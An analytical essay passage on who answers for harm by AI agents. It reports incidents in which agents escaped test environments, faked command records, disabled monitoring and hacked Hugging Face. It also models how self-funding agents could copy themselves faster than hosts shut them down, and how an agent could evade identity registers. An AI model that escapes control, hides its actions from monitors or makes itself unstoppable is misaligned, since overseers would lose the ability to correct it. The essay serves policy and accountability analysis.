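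The claim may become more plausible. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, and that researchers don't think better security will be enough. During the July incident, agents reached credentials for one of OpenAI's monitoring tools. Some also learned to make their records show one command while they ran another, though the investigators saw only harmless and easily noticed trials of this. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI has since reported that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

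But this does little to excuse the operator. A company that knows it may be unable to stop its agents has a stronger reason not to start them, or to give them less time and computing power. An operator has a better excuse if it reasonably trusted a safeguard that then failed. OpenAI had tested its test environment and trusted it, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. That is a fair defence for the first escape, but a much weaker one for an escape that came after staff had seen agents on the internet and in control of an internal service.

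The supervision argument is also weaker against small operators. OpenAI could read its models' reasoning, change their training and employ a security team, but the bookseller can only decide what her agent may use and for how long.

### When a surprise stops being one

A warning should count against an operator from the time she received it, or would have received it with reasonable attention, so that she isn't judged in hindsight. The agent's failed attempt to break out over the spreadsheet task on 8 May looks like an obvious warning now, but OpenAI reconstructed that month's events afterwards and dates the first sighting by its staff to late May.

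An organisation should usually answer for what its staff knew, even if the people who needed to know didn't hear about it. Otherwise a company could avoid blame by letting its teams ignore each other. But an individual leader who dealt with the July outage and had never heard of the message board may deserve little blame for restarting the tests. The company deserves more because it failed to pass on the information.

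The later event also doesn't have to repeat the earlier one exactly. After the July outage, OpenAI closed the gaps it had found, but its agents got out by another route about a day after testing resumed. Agents had already got past OpenAI's restrictions several times, so another escape was the same kind of event, even though each flaw may have been a surprise. OpenAI also had a warning from a separate project, in which a long-running model had found ways around restrictions. The company had paused that model, improved its safeguards and restored access several weeks before 20 July.

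Even so, someone warned that agents might get out could have expected a few unauthorised web searches, not an attack on Hugging Face. This distinction seems to matter in deciding how much blame OpenAI deserves, but it is a less convincing reason to let the tests continue. The tests prompted agents to exploit security flaws, and staff had already seen them take control of an internal service, so there was no good reason to think they would stop at searches.

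California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, goes further, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" in announcing a suit against OpenAI on 16 November, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The suit claims that the company's practices are a public nuisance, and asks a court to order the company to change them and give up any resulting profits. It also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). That number would be strong evidence of foreseeability only if most of the incidents came before July and were not trivial.

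OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This reply works against OpenAI on foreseeability, since a company can hardly be surprised by a problem its whole industry has identified, though it might be a good answer to a charge of being worse than its competitors. Alibaba's paper appeared about seven months before the attack. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, which strengthens Kajunju's point that only the first company could claim ignorance.

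OpenAI now requires staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most serious alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the run continued after a warning because nobody thought it had to stop. The new rule will interrupt some useful work, but the company no longer has to recognise how serious a problem is before it acts.

A small operator can't follow every incident report, so her own experience should count for more. Suppose an unwanted purchase would cost the bookseller $200, and approving purchases herself would take $10 of her time per run. If she reasonably puts the chance of an unwanted purchase at 1%, the expected loss is $2 per run and she can leave the agent alone. Then, on its tenth run, the agent buys a subscription she didn't want. A rate of one in ten would make the expected loss $20. Even if she thinks she was unlucky and settles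 on 6%, the expected loss is $12, which is still more than the $10 of her time. From then on she should approve the purchases herself or find a cheaper way to block unwanted ones.

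## Agents that pay for their own computing

The bookseller can stop her agent by closing the account that pays for it. She would lose that power if the agent earned its own money, kept it where she couldn't reach it and used it to rent its own machines.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues define a *self-sovereign agent* in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) as a persistent AI system that can acquire and spend resources to keep itself running, and can plan and act online without ongoing human involvement. They accept that no complete example exists yet, but argue that most of the parts do. An agent can keep money in a crypto wallet without the identity check a bank would require, and can spend that money on its own computing. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) gives the example of Venice.ai, which sells access to openly available models for cryptocurrency and doesn't require an account.

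### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues divide the path to full independence into four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long jobs with a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor, by ending the program or cancelling its keys |
| 2 | Earn, hold and spend enough to cover its own costs | The host whose machine it runs on |
| 3 | Start copies of itself with other hosts, and pass on its keys and memory | Only hosts that together shut copies down faster than new ones start |
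| 4 | Change its own methods and code when conditions change | The same hosts, but their countermeasures may stop working |

The sponsor loses control at level 2, but the host keeps it until level 3. A level 2 agent with $50,000 in its wallet would still stop as soon as its host switched off the machine. At level 3, each host can still switch off its own machines, but the agent keeps running elsewhere. The control-point argument depends on resource holders being able to withdraw the supply easily, and from level 3 no single holder can do that.

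A sponsor may still control an agent that earns its own money, because the sponsor may also have a key to the agent's wallet. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. In the first, each copy of the agent has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns. In the second, all the copies share one wallet with the developer, who can stop them by emptying it. In the third, each copy keeps a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into a shared one. They expect the second and third to appear first, because both pay the developer and so give someone a reason to build the agent. If they are right, most early self-funding agents will have someone who collects the profits and is an obvious person to hold accountable.

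### Whether an agent could cover its costs

An agent can fund itself if the money it expects to earn over some period at least covers what it spends:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + machines + transaction fees + failed attempts

Suppose an agent spends $25 on each freelance job it attempts and earns $100 if the client accepts the work. It breaks even if clients accept 25% of its jobs.

The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of whether agents can do that well. It measures how often their work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Qu and colleagues still cited that figure in April 2026 as a reason to doubt that agents could support themselves. At that rate, the agent in the invented example would lose an average of $22.50 a job, while at a 40% success rate it would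 make $15. But the 2.5% score is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of what agents can do now.

Even a newer score would be only suggestive, because the index measures the quality of the work, not whether a client would pay for it or how much the agent spent. An agent also has to win jobs. If it won one in ten bids and each bid cost $2, it would spend another $20 per job and need to succeed 45% of the time. It could improve its odds by choosing only work it does well, but other agents could do the same. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, expects competition between agents to push the price of such work down to subsistence level. If the $100 job paid only $60, the agent would need to succeed almost 42% of the time even without bidding costs, so one that succeeded 40% of the time would lose money.

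The model most likely to succeed may belong to a company that controls who can use it. An agent that relied on such a model would no longer depend on a sponsor, but it would depend on a supplier that could refuse to serve it. To avoid that, it would need a model that anyone can run, which might succeed less often.

Breaking even on average isn't enough for an agent to survive. In the simulated economy of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), an agent pays for each model call and each day of activity, earns credit for accepted tasks, and drops out when its balance reaches zero. Under a similar rule, an agent that started with $100 and attempted jobs costing $25 each, one at a time, could go bankrupt after four failures. If it broke even on average by succeeding exactly 25% of the time, it would be certain to go bankrupt eventually. With a 40% success rate, it would still have about a 23% chance of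 bankruptcy. Starting with $500 would reduce that chance to well under 1%, so whoever provides the first deposit strongly influences whether the agent survives.

There is little evidence of real earnings. Qu and colleagues cite one person's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that, according to its maker, can run for about a dollar an hour. At that rate, a week of continuous work would cost about $168, leaving about $32 before other expenses. That would satisfy the formula, but the result depends on two companies' prices and on the blogging platform continuing to pay.

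### Copies and shutdowns

An agent that pays its way can still disappear if its only host switches it off. To last, its copies have to start faster than hosts shut them down, which Qu and colleagues write as:

rate of starting copies > rate of shutdown

An agent's income limits how fast it can copy itself, because each new copy costs money. Suppose it takes $180 to rent a machine for a copy and give it a small reserve. An agent that makes $15 a day can then afford a copy every 12 days. If hosts take 30 days on average to find and shut down each copy, the copies will tend to multiply, but if hosts take 10 days, the copies will eventually all be shut down.

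Multiplying on average doesn't guarantee survival, because the host may find the first copy before it has started another. The standard birth-and-death model gives the chance of this kind of early failure. Let *s* be the rate at which each copy starts new ones, *d* the rate at which hosts shut each one down, and *q* the chance that a single copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The first thing that happens to the copy is either a shutdown, with probability d/(s + d), or a new copy, with probability s/(s + d). After a new copy, both lines have to die out, which has probability q². So:

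q = d/(s + d) + [s/(s + d)] × q²

When copies start faster than hosts shut them down, the chance that a single copy and all its descendants die out is q = d/s, where d is the rate at which hosts shut down each copy and s is the rate at which each copy starts new ones. If each copy starts a new one every 12 days and is shut down after 30, that chance is 12/30, or 40%. If someone released five copies at once, the chance that all of them and their descendants died out would be about 1%.

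In the model, copies disappear independently at constant rates, which probably makes an agent look harder to eliminate than it is. Copies run similar code, so a host that learns to recognise one could look for the rest. If they share a wallet or buy from the same model provider, one decision could stop them all. They would also compete with each other for jobs, which would slow the copying. A level 4 agent might adapt to some of this, but Qu and colleagues acknowledge that agents still often make themselves worse when they try to change their own methods.

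### What Spore.fun showed

The best-documented attempt to create self-funding agents is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network launched in December 2024. Phala rents out *trusted execution environments*, sealed parts of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied the experiment for four months and interviewed two of its core developers.

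Each agent issued a *meme coin*, a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble, and promoted it on the social network X. The agent was meant to pay for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin's total market value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If it did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent had to destroy itself.

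The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. If its computing cost a dollar an hour, that would last 13 years, provided the cryptocurrency kept its value. One lucky month can therefore keep an agent running long after it stops meeting the break-even condition.

The money came from speculators, though, not from customers who wanted work done. No single sponsor could cut the agents off, but they depended on the speculators' interest, which faded. Automated traders bought up the offspring's coins as soon as they appeared, and the developers had to write protective patches. The agents also depended on X, which limited how often they could post and could suspend them. They needed too much human help and permission to be called sovereign.

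Two sources disagree about whether the developers could have stopped the agents. According to the 2025 study, the developers had a kill switch that let them terminate any agent at will. But Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, write that the people who deployed the agents could not end them, read their processes or seize their funds. The 2025 study seems more reliable on this point because it draws on the interviews.

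Other experiments show less about survival. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a program that ran in 2022 on a test network, where the money has no real value. In *OpenLife* (2026), Masumori, Doi and colleagues gave language-model agents memory, internet access, a means of payment and a budget that works as a kind of metabolism. They present the work as a proof of concept.

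### Rogue and sovereign agents

Escaping human control is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to do serious harm. Ball uses *rogue* for agents that act without human knowledge or approval and *sovereign* for agents that pay their own bills and don't run in any one place where a human could shut them down. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were rogue but not sovereign, because their models stayed on OpenAI's computers and they didn't copy themselves or look for other machines. An agent that sold honest translations and paid for its own servers would be sovereign but not rogue.

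Ball thinks sovereign agents are inevitable and opposes a blanket ban. He argues that it would keep law-abiding agents out of legitimate work and push them towards crime, much as the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. The comparison isn't very convincing, because many people wanted drugs and had no legal substitute, while a customer who wants a translation can get it from an agent with an owner. The public would therefore lose little from a ban on releasing ownerless agents.

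Ball's other point, that a ban wouldn't stop everyone, is harder to answer. He has met people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release sovereign agents. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that central control can make such agents rarer but can't rule them out. Making them rarer would still prevent harm, although a few that copied themselves could do a lot of damage, as some early computer viruses did. Even with a ban, someone would have to be accountable for the agents that people released anyway.

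### Who would answer for the damage

Suppose the agent that flooded the print company's website had no contractor behind it and had been paying its own bills for a year. The company wants its $9,000 and wants the agent to stop, but an arrangement that achieves one may not achieve the other.

| Who or what answers | Could it pay the $9,000? | Could it stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The person who released the agent | Yes, if the company can find him and he has the money | Only if he kept a working key |
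| Hosts and payment services | Usually | Only on their own systems |
| A legal entity that holds the agent's assets | Up to the value of those assets | Perhaps, if a court seizes the money it needs |
| A posted stake | Up to the size of the stake | No, though losing it may deter |
| A registered identity | No | Wherever sellers check the register |

It seems fairest to begin with the person who released the agent. He couldn't have predicted everything it would do a year later. Two Spore.fun agents with identical code took opposite positions on human involvement in their offspring after just two weeks of different experiences. But he could foresee that a program he can't recall might harm somebody, and he gave up the chance to correct it. If he also collects a share of its income, the case against him is stronger, and the payments may help the company find him.

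Holding the user criminally liable may be harder. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, which the agent pursues by hiring people who don't know they are helping with a crime. Neither the user nor the hired people intended the crime, and the agent can't have criminal intent. Krook proposes making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge.

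The main objection to relying on the releaser is that he may be anonymous, dead, or unable to pay. The DN42 operator apparently couldn't pay. Punishing the releaser also may not stop the agent. In 2024 a court sentenced a co-founder of Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running. Hu and Rong use this case to distinguish an *accountability gap*, where nobody can find a responsible person, from an *incapacitation gap*, where someone can find him but he can't change the system. An incapacitation gap doesn't excuse the releaser from paying, because he can owe $9,000 even if he can't stop the agent.

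Hosts and payment services are easier to find, and they have power over agents that use a blockchain. Hu and Rong cite research showing that sanctions sharply reduced the money passing through Tornado Cash because the companies around it complied, although the program itself kept running. In the speculative design work *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) similarly expect control over ownerless agents to move to companies such as the issuers of *stablecoins* (cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency), which can freeze the coins.

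The objection is that hosts know little about their customers' work and can't look inside a trusted execution environment. If they had to pay for every loss their customers' agents caused, they might turn away many innocent people. A narrower duty would begin when a host receives a credible complaint, since the host can switch off a machine without seeing inside it. If the print company's loss built up evenly over 48 hours, and the host acted within two hours, the company would lose about $375. A host that ignored the complaint could owe the rest of the loss. But the agent might move to another host, and the company would have to find that host and complain again.

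A court could also seize the agent's own property to pay a claim. Leibo and colleagues compare this with the arrest of ships. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies, a court can seize and sell the ship to pay the claim, without having to consider the ship conscious. Qu and colleagues describe a similar, limited legal personality for agents, which would let people sue or fine an agent and require it to carry insurance without giving it human-like rights.

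The comparison with a ship is limited because a ship is valuable and has a physical location, while an agent could copy itself and move its money before a court acted. Qu and colleagues raise the more serious problem that legal personality could shield people from liability. Someone could release an agent with $500, take most of its profits, and leave the print company to recover the $9,000 it was owed from whatever remained. Qu and colleagues would therefore let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds but keep the people who enabled or profited from the agent liable for the rest.

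Another proposal, the *algorithmic corporation*, is a company that humans own and AI agents run. Hu and Rong object that its owners could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for what an agent does even though they can't stop it. But unlike the workers Elish describes, these owners would have chosen their position and would keep the profits, so it seems fair for them to bear the losses.

A *stake* is money set aside before anything goes wrong. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes that agents deposit cryptocurrency as security for the damage they may cause, with larger deposits for those with poor records. Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner gave a slave to do business with, which also limited the owner's potential losses.

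A stake would have to match the harm an agent can do, which may be far more than it earns. An agent that earns an average of $15 a job would need 600 jobs to save for a $9,000 stake. That could put useful agents out of business, but would also slow copying. If every copy needed its own $9,000 stake, the agent in the earlier example could afford a new copy every 612 days instead of every 12, and hosts could easily keep up with the copies. The main objection is that agents can avoid the requirement by trading only where nobody asks for a stake, and the agents that do this are the most likely to cause trouble.

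Registration could close some of those markets. Ball wants every agent to have a unique, permanent identifier that would lead to its human user, if it has one. An agent without a user would have its own entry, and if it committed a crime, it could lose access to legitimate business and have its assets frozen. He would protect anonymous speech but not anonymous access to large amounts of computing power.

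An identifier wouldn't compensate the print company, which would still need a stake or a solvent owner to recover its money from. A banned agent could also easily evade the ban if it can copy itself and register again. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which a business's owners set up to leave their old debts behind. Ball considers tying identifiers to the underlying model, so that enough misconduct would ban every ownerless agent that used it. Copying would then no longer help an agent evade a ban, but the ban would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong.

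Requiring a human owner for every agent may not solve the problem. Hu and Fangting imagine a 2035 technical standard that requires each agent to have a human owner and a named heir. In their fictional scenario, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks, invents an owner and inherits itself. Agents can already hire people for small jobs through RentAHuman, a website Krook describes. If an agent paid someone $50 to sit for a face scan, the register would list an owner, but the agent's creditors would have nobody to collect from.
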